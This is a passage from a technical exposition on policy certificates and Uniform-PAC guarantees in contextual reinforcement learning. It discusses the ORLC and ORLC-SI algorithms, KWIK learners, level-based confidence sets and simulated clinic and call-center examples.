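and also shrink at a stated rate $F$, in one of two senses:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}\varepsilon_k \le F(T) \ \text{ for all } T \quad \text{(cumulative)}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\mathbf 1\{\varepsilon_k>\varepsilon\} \le F(\varepsilon) \ \text{ for all } \varepsilon \quad \text{(mistake)}.$$

The cumulative version limits the sum of the certificates, and the mistake version limits how many of them exceed any given threshold.

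The probability applies to the whole run, so with $\delta = 0.05$ there is a 95% chance that no patient gets a certificate smaller than her gap. If each certificate only had its own 95% chance of being valid, about 500 of 10,000 patients could get one that was too small. The stronger requirement makes certificates larger, but a rare patient gets the same protection as a common one. In the remaining 5% of runs, the definition doesn't limit how many certificates are too small.

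Certificates can shrink in the cumulative sense without ever becoming useful for rare patients. Suppose rare patients arrive as patients 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the program certifies a gap of 1 for each of them and 0 for everyone else. The certificates for the first $T$ patients sum to at most $\sqrt T$, which is an excellent cumulative bound, but the certificate for a rare patient stays at 1 however many the program treats. A mistake bound rules this out because it allows only finitely many certificates to exceed any positive threshold.

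Dann and colleagues proved a mistake bound for ORLC, their algorithm for finite MDPs without context. For ORLC-SI, which handles context, they proved only a cumulative bound. Their example with two alternating contexts shows that ORLC-SI can keep issuing large certificates forever.

### Regret and PAC bounds follow

If the certificates are valid, the gaps cannot add up to more than the certificates do:

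$$R(T) = \sum_{k=1}^{T}\Delta_k \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{T}\varepsilon_k \;\le\; F(T).$$

A cumulative IPOC bound is therefore also a regret bound of the same size. Every gap above $\varepsilon$ has a certificate above $\varepsilon$, so a mistake IPOC bound also limits the number of gaps above $\varepsilon$ for every $\varepsilon$ at once, which is the Uniform-PAC criterion. Dann and colleagues show that a mistake bound of the usual form, $C/\varepsilon^2$, implies a cumulative bound of order $\sqrt{CT}$.

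A regret bound does not imply an IPOC bound, because it does not assign a number to each patient. In the clinic with eight patients, where the third had a gap of 0.40 and the others had none, the regret bound of 0.5 could not show which patient had the gap. Suppose the clinic also issues valid certificates that add up to at most 1. The third patient's certificate must be at least 0.40, and at most two of the eight certificates can be that large. A doctor who reviews every case with a certificate of 0.40 or more will therefore see at most two patients, including the third.

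Certificates also help the clinic decide when to stop learning. The smallest certificate so far cannot exceed the average, so if the certificates sum to at most $\sqrt{CT}$ after $T$ episodes, the program must issue one of at most $\varepsilon$ within about $C/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. If there is no context, the policy with that certificate is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for everyone, and the clinic can use it from then on. With only a regret bound, one usually picks a past policy at random. Dann and colleagues note that the number of episodes needed then grows like $1/\delta$ instead of $\ln(1/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the failure probability. For a failure probability of one in a thousand, these factors are 1,000 and about 7.

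With context, a small certificate applies only to the patient for whom it was issued. The program may certify a gap of 0.02 for a common type of patient in the morning, then issue a bound too large to be useful for a rare type in the afternoon.

### Answering only when the answer is certain

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced KWIK, a framework for programs that signal when they cannot make a reliable prediction, eleven years before policy certificates. Inputs arrive one at a time, and for each one the learner either predicts the output or returns "I don't know". A run fails if any prediction differs from the true value by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, fixed in advance, and the probability of failure may not exceed $\delta$. After an "I don't know", the learner observes the output, possibly with noise, and the number of such answers must stay below a fixed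 limit.

One of their examples is a bar whose regulars include a troublemaker and a peacemaker. A fight breaks out whenever the troublemaker is there without the peacemaker. The learner sees who is there each evening and must predict whether there will be a fight, without knowing who the two are. With 20 regulars, there are 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The learner makes a prediction only when all the pairs consistent with past evenings lead to the same one. Otherwise it returns "I don't know", and the evening's outcome rules out at least one pair. It therefore returns "I don't know" at most 379 times, although more than a million different groups of regulars could turn up.

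Noise considerably raises the number of times the learner may return "I don't know". In Li and colleagues' analysis, a learner estimating the probability that a coin comes up heads to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, returns "I don't know" 185 times. For a linear function of $d$ features, the limit is $d$ without noise and grows like $d^3/\varepsilon^4$ with noise, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. With ten features and a tolerance of 0.1, $d^3/\varepsilon^4$ is ten million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

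Requiring a learner never to be wrong can make it refuse to answer extremely often. Suppose the output is "yes" exactly when certain of $n$ yes-or-no conditions all hold. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can find the right conditions after at most $n+1$ mistakes, but Li and colleagues show that a KWIK learner may have to return "I don't know" about $2^{n/2}$ times. For 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes, compared with possibly a million or so refusals. In a clinic where every refusal meant a call to a doctor, it would be far more practical to let the program make a few small mistakes.

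A policy certificate is a number that different users can compare with different thresholds, whereas a KWIK learner only signals whether it can predict within a tolerance that someone has to choose before the run starts. A hospital might call a doctor at 0.1, and a shop might tolerate 0.5. KWIK guarantees also cover predictions, such as the probability that symptoms return, rather than the performance of a policy. Researchers in reinforcement learning use KWIK learners as components that direct exploration, as Modi and colleagues do with an estimation routine that signals when it cannot predict. The resulting guarantee is an ordinary PAC bound, which gives the user no information about the policy for the next episode.

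### From a patient's context to a certificate

ORLC-SI (Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Certificates and Side Information) extends the optimistic algorithm of Abbasi-Yadkori and Neu. The older algorithm computes an upper limit on the best achievable return and uses it to choose a policy. ORLC-SI also computes a lower limit on the return of the chosen policy.

When a patient arrives, the program observes her two context vectors, one for rewards and one for transitions. For every state and action, it uses regularized least squares to estimate the mean reward $\hat r(s,a)$ and the probabilities $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$ of the next states, and clips the estimates to $[0,1]$. It also computes a width $\phi^{(r)}$ for the reward and a width $\phi^{(p)}$ for each probability. Each width is a multiplier times the norm of her context, as in the case of a single treatment.

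Next it plans backward from the last step, once optimistically and once pessimistically:

$$\tilde Q_h(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \phi^{(r)} + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde V_{h+1}(s') + \phi^{(p)}\sum_{s'}\tilde V_{h+1}(s'),$$

$$\underline Q_h(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \phi^{(r)} + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\underline V_{h+1}(s') - \phi^{(p)}\sum_{s'}\underline V_{h+1}(s').$$

The widths depend on $s$ and $a$, which the notation leaves out. Each probability may be off by up to $\phi^{(p)}$, so the error in the expected future reward is at most $\phi^{(p)}$ times the sum of the values of all the next states. The program clips values to between 0 and the number of remaining steps. In each state it selects the action with the highest optimistic value. That value becomes $\tilde V_h(s)$, and the pessimistic value of the same action becomes $\underline V_h(s)$.

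Suppose a treatment has two visits and a patient's symptoms are either controlled or uncontrolled. The reward width is 0.05 and the transition width is 0.04 throughout. At the last visit, the selected action has an estimated reward of 0.80 if her symptoms are controlled and 0.40 if they are not. The optimistic values are 0.85 and 0.45, and the pessimistic values are 0.75 and 0.35. At the first visit, her symptoms are uncontrolled and the selected action is to raise the dose. This action has an estimated reward of 0.40 and an estimated 60% chance that her symptoms will be controlled at the last visit.

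| | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at the initial visit | 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.450 | 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.350 |
| Expected reward at the last visit | 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.690 | 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.590 |
| Allowance for wrong probabilities | 0.04 × (0.85 + 0.45) = 0.052 | −0.04 × (0.75 + 0.35) = −0.044 |
| Total | 1.192 | 0.896 |

The program issues the difference at the start state, $\varepsilon_k = \tilde V_1(s_1) - \underline V_1(s_1)$, which is about 0.30 here. Then it carries out the policy and updates its data for the states and actions that occurred. If the widths are correct, the values at the start state are in the order

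$$\underline V_1 \;\le\; \rho_k(\pi_k) \;\le\; \rho_k^\star \;\le\; \tilde V_1 ,$$

so the patient's return under this policy lies between 0.896 and 1.192, and so does the best achievable return. The gap is at most 0.30, where the largest possible gap is 2.

The allowance for errors in the estimated probabilities is too large, because it lets the chances of controlled and uncontrolled symptoms both exceed their estimates at the same time. For their simulations, Dann and colleagues used a version that requires the probabilities to add up to 1. In the example, the chance of controlled symptoms can then range only from 56% to 64%, and the certificate falls from 0.30 to 0.23, while the theoretical guarantee stays the same.

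With one step and one state, the certificate is the full width of the selected treatment's confidence interval. In the clinic with 900 common patients and 9 rare ones on each treatment, a common patient gets a certificate of 0.24 and a rare one gets 1. Even 0.24 overstates how much better the other treatment could be. If the estimates for a common patient are 0.70 and 0.50, the intervals run from 0.58 to 0.82 and from 0.38 to 0.62, so the other treatment can be better by at most 0.62 − 0.58 = 0.04. ORLC-SI issues 0.24 because it subtracts the selected treatment's lower limit from its upper limit, which measures how uncertain that treatment's return is. A clinic that only wanted to know whether to switch could use 0.04.

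### The difficulty of the lower limit

The upper limit has to exceed the best achievable return, which does not depend on the data the program has collected. The lower limit has to stay below the return of the current policy, which the program selected using the same data it now uses to evaluate that policy.

Ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable for a treatment selected because it had the best results. Suppose 20 treatments each help exactly half of patients, and a clinic has tried each on 100 people. The treatment with the best record will probably have helped about 59 of its 100 patients. If the clinic computes an ordinary 95% interval for this treatment, the lower end will be above the true rate of 50% about 40% of the time. The interval is reliable for a treatment chosen in advance, but the clinic chose this one because its results were unusually good.

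With 20 treatments, the clinic can correct for this by making every interval somewhat wider. A treatment with several steps has far more possible policies. With 10 states, 40 actions and 5 steps, there are $40^{50}$, or about $10^{80}$, and the lower limit has to hold for whichever one the program selects using the data.

The difficulty in the proof is the term $\sum_{s'}(\hat P - P)(s')\,V(s')$, the error in the expected future value. For the upper limit, $V$ is the value of the optimal policy, which does not depend on the data, so the error shrinks like that of a simple average. For the lower limit, $V$ is the value of the current policy, which changes with the data. Dann and colleagues therefore bound the total error in the transition probabilities, which covers every possible $V$ at once. In the simple form of ORLC, this makes the lower widths $2\sqrt S$ times as large as the upper ones,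 or 6.3 times with ten states.

They improved on the simple form by using the upper and lower limits together. When the two are close, the current policy's values must be close to the optimal ones, so the program can treat them almost as fixed. For small $\varepsilon$, the number of certificates above $\varepsilon$ then grows like $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$, instead of $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ for the simple form. With 10 states and 5 steps, that is 50 times fewer. According to the Stanford AI Lab, the lower limits also allowed tighter upper limits, and ORLC became the first algorithm with an optimal PAC bound in the leading term for finite MDPs. The authors had introduced certificates to benefit users, but the certificates also made the program learn faster.

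ORLC-SI lacks this refinement. Its widths bound each transition probability separately, so they are valid for any policy, and the algorithm uses them for both upper and lower bounds. With a constant context and the same 10 states and 5 steps, its cumulative bound is about 50 times as large as ORLC's, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

### A guarantee larger than the largest possible loss

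Theorem 5 of Dann and colleagues gives the cumulative IPOC bound for ORLC-SI. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all certificates are valid and their sum after $T$ episodes is at most of order

$$\sqrt{S^3AH^4T}\;\lambda\,\big(d^{(p)}+d^{(r)}\big)\,\log\frac{\xi_{x^{(p)}}^2+\xi_{x^{(r)}}^2}{\lambda\delta}$$

up to further logarithmic factors. Here $d^{(r)}$ and $d^{(p)}$ are the numbers of features for rewards and transitions, $\lambda$ is the regularizer, and the $\xi$ terms are upper limits on the lengths of the context vectors.

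The sum grows like $\sqrt T$ because each patient's data help most with similar patients. If her context has a large norm, her data add a lot of information in that direction, so the next similar patient's context has a smaller norm. For one group of patients on one treatment, with one-hot contexts and a regularizer of 1, the norms are 1, 0.71, 0.58 and so on. The first thousand add up to about 62, compared with 1,000 without any learning. The proof applies this argument to every state and action and multiplies the norms by their largest possible multiplier. The factor $S^3$ arises because the data are spread over $SA$ pairs and each pair has $S$ transition probabilities to estimate.

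The theorem's regret bound improves on that of Abbasi-Yadkori and Neu by a factor that grows with the number of states and steps, although their model was different, being generalized linear. Dann and colleagues attribute at least part of the improvement to better use of data. The earlier algorithm estimated a transition only from the occasions when it happened, whereas ORLC-SI also uses those when it could have happened but did not. *No-regret Exploration in Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Modi and Tewari, 2019) returned to generalized linear models and improved on the earlier regret bounds for the linear case.

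The theorem guarantees that the average certificate tends to zero, but it can take a very long time to say anything about a real service. Dann and colleagues simulated a problem with 10 states, 40 actions, 5 steps, 10 reward features, 1 transition feature and 4 million episodes. No certificate can exceed 5, so their sum cannot exceed 20 million. Without constants and logarithms, and with a regularizer of 1, the theorem gives

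$$\sqrt{10^3\cdot 40\cdot 5^4\cdot 4\cdot10^6}\,\times 11 \;=\; 10^7\times 11 \;=\; 110 \text{ million},$$

which is more than five times that maximum. The proof also states explicit constants. With a failure probability of 0.05, they raise the bound to about 20 billion, a thousand times the maximum. The bound would drop below the trivial one only after some nine trillion episodes. A call center with a million calls a day would need about 25,000 years.

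Individual certificates can be informative long before then, because the program computes them from the actual data and the current patient's context, not from the theorem. The theorem has to hold for every problem of a given size and every sequence of contexts, so its proof replaces each quantity with its largest possible value. For the clinic with 1,818 patients and two treatments, the same proof limits the sum of the certificates to about 6,600, more than three times the largest possible sum. Yet the next common patient gets a certificate of 0.24. Her certificate is valid because the confidence widths are valid, and that part of the proof does not depend on how fast certificates shrink.

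### What has to be true for a certificate to be valid

Dann and colleagues assume nothing about which patients come or in what order, so their guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the contexts. A sudden rush of unusual patients would make the certificates larger but not invalid. In this respect, the guarantee is much stronger than recent regret bounds that assume independent contexts.

However, the relation between context and outcome must be linear in features the program already has. In the clinic that had never treated an old patient with kidney disease, the linear model's interval missed the true success rate. ORLC-SI would have certified a gap based on that interval, and the certificate could have been too small. Li and colleagues made the same kind of assumption for KWIK learners and left the case where it fails as an open problem. Their limit on the number of "I don't know"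 answers must hold even in that case, although the predictions need not be accurate. A program with the wrong model may therefore stop answering "I don't know" within the limit and make wrong predictions from then on.

The assumption is harder to defend if the features come from a neural network. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns that linear bounds can then give misleading confidence. He recommends fitting a linear model to data from a random policy and checking whether its errors on held-out data grow with the number of steps. A hospital could hardly prescribe drugs at random to run this check. Even if it could, an error that affected one patient in a thousand would barely change the result.

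The widths also assume that each unknown vector is no longer than $\sqrt d$, and whether this is true can depend on the units. In the clinic with two features, the limit is about 1.41, and drug A has the vector (0.7, −0.4). If the clinic recorded kidney impairment on a scale from 0 to 0.1 instead of 0 to 1, the same drug would have the vector (0.7, −4), and the program's widths could be too small until it had enough data. The program can use a larger limit, but it has to set that limit before it starts.

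The parameters also have to stay the same. If bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, the program still counts every earlier patient as evidence, so its certificates remain small while the drug stops working.

Human intervention can also affect the guarantee. Dann and colleagues note that their theory covers interventions that let the program's policy run, such as lowering the price, and that how other interventions affect learning is an open question. If a doctor takes over every case with a large certificate and the program learns nothing from her decisions, it gets no data on those patients and their certificates never shrink. If the program does learn from her decisions, it may be learning from choices she based on something outside the context, such as how frail a patient looked. Patients who got the stronger drug would then differ from the others in ways the program cannot observe,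 and its confidence widths would no longer be reliable.

### Certificates since 2019

*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2020) extends the idea to problems where one action also reveals what other actions would have done, and proves an IPOC bound for its algorithm. As with ORLC-SI, the proof depends on the policy's value and the optimal value both lying between a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate.

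Steier recommends that an organization monitor the certificate as the program learns, collect data until the certificate falls below a chosen tolerance, and only then deploy the policy. This is useful when an auditor wants evidence about the policy in use now, not just a long-run guarantee. But his definition does not include a context for each episode, and the certificate bounds the gap averaged over an episode's possible starting states.

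This average can be small even when the gap is large for a few patients. If the gap is at most 0.01 for 99% of patients and could be as large as 1 for the rest, the average is at most about 0.02, and a hospital with a tolerance of 0.05 would deploy the policy for everyone. If the hospital instead applied that tolerance to a separate certificate for each patient, as ORLC-SI allows, it would use the policy for the 99% and send the rest to a doctor.

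## Tests of the alarm in simulated services

Researchers can't check an optimality certificate against a real customer's gap because they can't observe that gap. Dann and colleagues tested their certificates in simulations, where they set the expected reward of every action and could calculate the gap exactly. Their main example is modeled on a call center.

### A surge of unusual callers

After a regional outage, an automated dialogue system may suddenly receive many calls of a kind it has rarely handled. The simulation uses the problem with 10 states, 40 actions and 5 steps for which the theorem's guarantee exceeded the largest possible loss. Each caller's context is a list of ten numbers that add up to 1, representing a mixture of ten concerns. During the first 2 million calls, four rare concerns together make up about 1% of the average context, and about 3% of callers have more than a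 tenth of their context in them. Then all ten concerns become equally common, so those four make up 40% of the average context, and about 98% of callers have more than a tenth of their context in them.

When the mix of callers changed, the optimality gap and the certificates both jumped. The program had little data on how its actions worked for callers with the rare concerns, so it chose worse actions for them and its confidence widths were large. The correlation between certificates and gaps was 0.94, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall in exact proportion.

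A certificate can rise with the first unusual caller because the program calculates it from her context, without waiting for results. A manager who watched only the results would notice the problem later. If the share of satisfied callers fell from 80% to 70%, the standard error after 50 calls would still be almost 6 percentage points, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

This early warning works only if the context includes whatever is unusual about the call. If an outage makes the usual advice useless and nothing in the context indicates it, the certificates stay small while the gap grows, as with the antibiotic that stops working. The simulation did not test this case, because the expected reward of each action in a given context never changed. The transition probabilities did not depend on the context.

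A jump in both the certificates and the gaps can by itself produce a correlation of about 0.94. Suppose the change comes halfway through, and the gap is equally often 0 or 0.2 before it and equally often 0.5 or 0.7 after it. A program that certified 0.5 for everyone in the first half and 1 for everyone in the second would be useless for picking out individual callers, yet its certificates would have a correlation of 0.93 with the gaps. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so certificates ten times as large would have the same correlation.

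### Missed cases and false alarms

Dann and colleagues ran another test, without a sudden change, on a contextual bandit with 40 actions and ten context features, a few of which were rare throughout. Over 8 million episodes, the correlation between certificates and gaps was 0.88.

In another test, a company wants to lower the price whenever its policy is more than 0.2 from optimal. The largest possible gap is 1, and choosing actions at random would give an average gap of about a third. The company cannot observe the gap, so it lowers the price whenever the certificate exceeds 0.2. The gap was also above 0.2 in more than 42% of these cases. The rest, up to 58%, were false alarms.

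| | Certificate above 0.2 | Certificate 0.2 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Gap above 0.2 | more than 42 of every 100 alarms | none, if the certificates are valid |
| Gap 0.2 or less | up to 58 of every 100 alarms | all customers without an alarm |

The two error rates differ so much because a certificate is an upper bound on the gap. The program misses a case only if it issues a certificate of at most 0.2 for a customer whose gap is larger than 0.2, and such a certificate is invalid. If the model's assumptions hold, the probability that this happens even once in the whole run is at most $\delta$. False alarms have no such guarantee, since a certificate of 0.9 is valid even when the gap is zero.

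A company that gets too many alarms can raise the threshold and still limit its losses. If it responds only to certificates above 0.4, it will miss some customers with gaps between 0.2 and 0.4, but none with a gap above 0.4. The number missed depends on the service, and the theory does not provide an estimate.

The 42% figure is hard to judge without knowing how common large gaps were overall. If 4% of all episodes had a gap above 0.2, episodes with an alarm would be about ten times as likely as the average episode to have one. If 40% did, the company could have picked customers at random with almost the same success. The correlation of 0.88 makes the second case unlikely.

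Many of the false alarms probably come from conservative confidence intervals. With a regularizer of 1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the width formula gives a certificate of 0.2 only after the program has taken the same action for about 3,100 customers with the same context. The program's interval is then ±0.10, while an ordinary 95% interval from 3,100 yes-or-no results would be at most ±0.018. In most cases the program's interval is far wider than the actual error.

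Other false alarms would remain even with much narrower intervals, because a program with little data on a customer may still choose the best action for her. A reviewer may find nothing to improve, but nobody could have known that from the program's data.

### What the simulations leave out

To save computing time, Dann and colleagues changed the context, certificate and policy in the bandit test only once every 1,000 episodes. The 8 million episodes therefore contain only 8,000 separate draws of a customer's context, as if each customer called 1,000 times in a row and got the same action every time. If the program tries a bad action, it repeats it 1,000 times, whereas a live service could switch actions after one call. It is hard to know whether this raised or lowered the share of false alarms.

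The published plot for this test shows one representative run, and both correlations are single values with no range over repeated runs. A different random set of rewards could give a somewhat different correlation or share of false alarms.

The most serious limitation is that the researchers generated the data from the same linear model that the program assumes. They drew the unknown reward vectors at random with every entry between 0 and 1, so the vectors also satisfy the length limit that the widths require. The tests therefore show how large valid certificates are in practice, but not whether certificates would be valid in a service where the model is wrong. A real call center could miss cases for this reason without any warning.

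The simulated problems are also small. A real dialogue system handles free-form speech, and its designers would probably use a neural network instead of a table of ten states. The Stanford AI Lab describes certificates for such systems as future work.

### Sudden drops with familiar customers

A much simpler alarm might have worked in the call-center test. A program could count the similar callers it has handled and warn a person when the number is low. Dann and colleagues raise this objection and answer it with their test of 100 actions and no context, in which such a count would miss every drop in performance. That test used the ORLC algorithm. About 85 of the actions had an expected reward of zero, and the rest had random rewards between 0 and 1.

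When ORLC retried inferior actions, its certificates rose along with the gap, because a certificate depends on how much data the program has on the action it is about to take. Suppose that one of two actions succeeds 80% of the time and the other 40%, the estimates match these rates, and the confidence width is $2/\sqrt n$ after $n$ trials. If the program has tried the worse action 22 times, that action's upper limit is 0.40 + 0.43 = 0.83. This limit does not change while the program does not try the worse action again. Meanwhile, the better action's upper limit falls toward 0.80 as data accumulate and eventually drops below 0.83.

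| Trials of the better action so far | Next choice | Gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 5,700 | worse action | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| about 13,800 | worse action | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| about 58,800 | worse action | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| any other number above 5,700 | better action | 0 | 0.05, falling toward 0 |

After its 25th trial, the worse action has an upper limit of 0.80. The better action's upper limit stays above that, so the program does not try the worse action again. In each of the three late trials, the certificate rises from 0.05 or less to more than 0.80, although the customer is no different from the thousands before her. A person who saw the certificate could tell the program to use the better action instead.

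This kind of warning works especially well with an optimistic program, because an action with a low estimate can have the highest upper limit only if its interval is wide. Certificates are therefore large in exactly the episodes where the program tries a risky action to learn.

ORLC also learned faster in simulations. Dann and colleagues compared it with UCBVI-BF and UBEV, the algorithms with the tightest earlier regret and PAC bounds, on random problems without context that had 20 states and 4 actions. ORLC reached the optimal policy much sooner when episodes had 10 steps, and its lead was greater when they had 50. The published curves come from single runs, although the researchers report consistent results on other random problems.

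### Two alternating customers

Large certificates eventually stop in the example with two actions, but they may never stop with ORLC-SI. In Proposition 30, Dann and colleagues prove that, for any $\varepsilon$ below 1, they can choose two alternating contexts so that ORLC-SI issues certificates of at least $\varepsilon$ infinitely often, with probability 1.

The construction has two actions and two types of customer, A and B, who arrive in turn. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.2. Action 1 then gives a reward of 0.6 to type A and 0.4 to type B, and action 2 does the reverse. For simplicity, let the context be (1, 0) for type A and (0, 1) for type B. Suppose $n_A$ customers of type A and $n_B$ customers of type B have received action 2. With a regularizer of 1, the confidence width of action 2 for the next customer of type A is

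$$\frac{\sqrt2+\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\frac5\delta+\tfrac14\ln\big((n_A+1)(n_B+1)\big)}}{\sqrt{n_A+1}} .$$

Action 2 is the right one for type B, so the program keeps using it for those customers and $n_B$ grows without limit. If the program has stopped giving action 2 to type A, $n_A$ stays the same. The numerator of the width then grows slowly while the denominator is fixed, so the upper limit of action 2 for type A rises until it exceeds that of action 1, which is close to 0.6 by then. The program then gives a customer of type A the worse action, with a gap of 0.2 and a certificate of about 0.4. This trial raises $n_A$ by one and narrows the width a little, but more customers of type B will widen it again.

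Data on type B contain no information about type A, but they raise the multiplier that both types share. ORLC avoids this problem because its width for an action depends only on how often the program has tried that action in the same state.

The published proof uses contexts that are mixtures, such as (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), but its diagonal data matrix is exact only for contexts like (1, 0) and (0, 1). The conclusion still holds for the mixtures, because part of type A's context lies in a direction that data from type B customers do not cover. The norm of type A's context therefore cannot shrink to zero, no matter how many type B customers arrive.

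In practice the extra mistakes are extremely rare. With a failure probability of 0.05, the formula gives the following totals.

| Customers of each type so far | Type A customers who received the worse action |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 260 |
| 1 million | about 400 |
| 1 billion | about 490 |
| 1 trillion | about 550 |

Between the millionth and the trillionth customer of type A, only about 150 receive the worse action, too few for a call center to notice. The result matters more for theory, because it rules out a mistake bound for ORLC-SI and, since the actions chosen in these episodes are actually suboptimal, a Uniform-PAC bound as well. Dann and colleagues expected that an algorithm with a mistake bound would need entirely different confidence sets.

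### Sorting the data into levels

Two years later, He, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, found a way to stop the multiplier from growing in linear bandits. They first showed that OFUL, a standard optimistic algorithm, has the same weakness. In their example, a slightly modified OFUL serves $K$ customers for whom both actions are equally good and whose results depend on only one feature. It then serves about $\ln K$ customers whose results depend on a different feature. The earlier customers have raised the multiplier so much that the program chooses almost at random for the later ones and is wrong about half the time. With a million earlier customers, that means about seven mistakes. The number of mistakes grows slowly but without bound as $K$ increases, so no finite limit holds for every $K$.

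The algorithm UPAC-OFUL divides past cases among separate data sets called levels. It describes each case by a vector $x$ that combines the customer's context with the action. After choosing an action, the program calculates the norm of $x$ using only the data in level 1. If the norm is more than 1/2, the case goes into level 1. Otherwise the program repeats the calculation with the data in level 2, where the threshold is 1/4, then with level 3, where it is 1/8, and so on. The case goes into the lowest level that still has little data on cases like it.

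In a clinic where each patient belongs to exactly one group, the norm after $n$ similar cases is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$. For each combination of group and drug, level 1 therefore accepts 3 cases, level 2 accepts 15, level 3 accepts 63, and level $l$ accepts $4^l-1$. If a million patients from a common group have taken a drug, their cases reach level 10. With nine patients from a rare group, three cases go in level 1 and six in level 2.

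Each level also has a limited size when contexts are mixtures. The program admits a case to level $l$ only if its squared norm is more than $4^{-l}$. But the squared norms of $m$ cases in one data set can add up to at most $2d\ln(1+m/d)$, where $d$ is the number of features. It follows that

$$(m-1)\,4^{-l}\le 2d\ln(1+m/d),$$

and this cannot hold for large $m$, because the left side grows faster than the right. He and colleagues derive a limit of $17\,d\,l\,4^l$ cases per level.

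Since no level can grow forever, each one can have a fixed multiplier, $\beta_l = 6\sqrt{dl\ln(dl/\delta)}$, that does not depend on how many customers the program has served. Each level gives a valid upper limit for each action, so the program can use the lowest of an action's limits, and it picks the action whose lowest limit is highest. In the clinic, another million common patients would create more levels but not widen the rare group's intervals in levels 1 and 2. For the same reason, the program does not keep returning to the worse action for type A.

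With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ in at most order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, for every $\varepsilon$ at once. According to He and colleagues, this was the first Uniform-PAC bound for contextual bandits. It implies nearly the same regret as OFUL's, and it does not require the contexts to come from a fixed distribution.

### From bounds on gaps to certificates

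The theorem limits the gaps, which nobody can observe, and UPAC-OFUL does not issue certificates. For bandits, however, the proof shows that when a case goes to a level $l$ above level 1, the gap in that round is at most $2\beta_{l-1}$ times the norm of $x$ in level $l-1$. The program can calculate this bound before it takes the action, so it could issue the bound as a valid certificate. The same argument that limits the number of large gaps would limit the number of large certificates. A mistake IPOC bound for linear bandits therefore seems to follow, although He and colleagues do not state one.

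Certificates based on levels would shrink far too slowly for most services. In the clinic with two drugs and two groups, ORLC-SI certifies a gap of 0.2 after about 1,500 patients from each group have taken each drug. With the constants in the theorem, a certificate based on levels would need about 1.3 million patients from the same group to take the same drug. He and colleagues chose these constants for the proof and allowed for noisier rewards, so they could certainly be smaller. Still, a clinic choosing between the two would be better off with ORLC-SI, whose extra mistakes are too rare to matter.

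For problems with several steps, the same paper presents FLUTE, an algorithm that applies levels to *linear MDPs*, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action. The number of episodes with a gap above $\varepsilon$ is at most of order $d^3H^5/\varepsilon^2$, again up to logarithmic factors. A finite MDP with side information does not generally fit this model. One could add the caller's context to the state, but the context would have to stay the same from one step to the next, so the probability of moving to a state with a different context would be zero. Transition probabilities that follow this rule are not linear in the context, except in special cases such as when each caller belongs to exactly one group.

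*Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (Wu, He and Gu, 2023) came closer. It extended the levels to nonlinear bandits and to a broad class of multi-step problems that includes *linear mixture MDPs*. The known features in these MDPs may describe the next state as well as the current state and action, so they can include the rule that the context stays the same. The result therefore appears to give a Uniform-PAC bound for finite MDPs with linear side information. But it assumes that the program already has the correct rewards and has to learn only the transitions, whereas in the simulated call center only the rewards depended on the context.

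Neither paper provides a certificate for a multi-step episode before it starts. Their proofs bound the gap by the widths for the states and actions that the episode visits, plus random terms that depend on which states come up. These terms largely cancel over many episodes, which is enough to limit the number of large gaps. But they may not cancel for a single caller, and the program cannot calculate them in advance. ORLC-SI avoids this problem by planning backward over every state the caller might reach.

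One could try to combine the two methods by using widths from levels in ORLC-SI's backward planning, but would then have to prove that the resulting certificates shrink at a useful rate. None of these papers proves this, and later work on contextual MDPs by Modi and Tewari and by Deng and colleagues concerns regret and average gaps. In March 2026, Steier described certificates only for finite MDPs without context. A mistake bound on certificates for finite MDPs with side information therefore still seems to be an open problem.

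### Mistakes that come late

A Uniform-PAC bound limits the number of large gaps but allows them to occur very late. In the example with two actions, the program made its last mistake after about 58,800 trials of the better action. In *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) consider this unacceptable in clinical trials, where later patients should benefit from what doctors have learned from earlier ones. They propose a stronger guarantee, under which the gap in every round $t$ stays below a function of $t$ that eventually shrinks, at best roughly like $1/\sqrt t$.

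Optimistic algorithms provably cannot achieve this rate, whereas algorithms that permanently eliminate inferior actions can. In the same example, an elimination algorithm would alternate between the two actions until their intervals no longer overlapped, which takes about 100 trials of each, and then never use the worse action again. The optimistic program used the worse action only 25 times, but those uses were spread over almost 59,000 customers. If a doctor has to be present whenever the program might experiment, elimination is much easier to supervise because its experiments end after about 200 patients.

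The results of Liu and colleagues apply when the available decisions stay the same in every round. When contexts change, no algorithm can guarantee a small gap from the round number alone, because even the millionth customer may be unlike any before her, and the program then has no data on which action suits her. A bound that is valid for her and still small for familiar customers has to depend on the context.

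## A clinician takes over part of a treatment

Dann and colleagues suggest that in healthcare, a clinician could take over an episode. Her policy would then replace the program's, but the certificate contains no information about how well she would do.

### When the clinician would do worse

An optimality certificate compares the program with the best possible policy, which may not be the clinician's. Suppose a hospital calls a clinician whenever the certificate exceeds 0.2. The hospital also has an interval for the clinicians' own return, calculated from similar patients they treated without the program.

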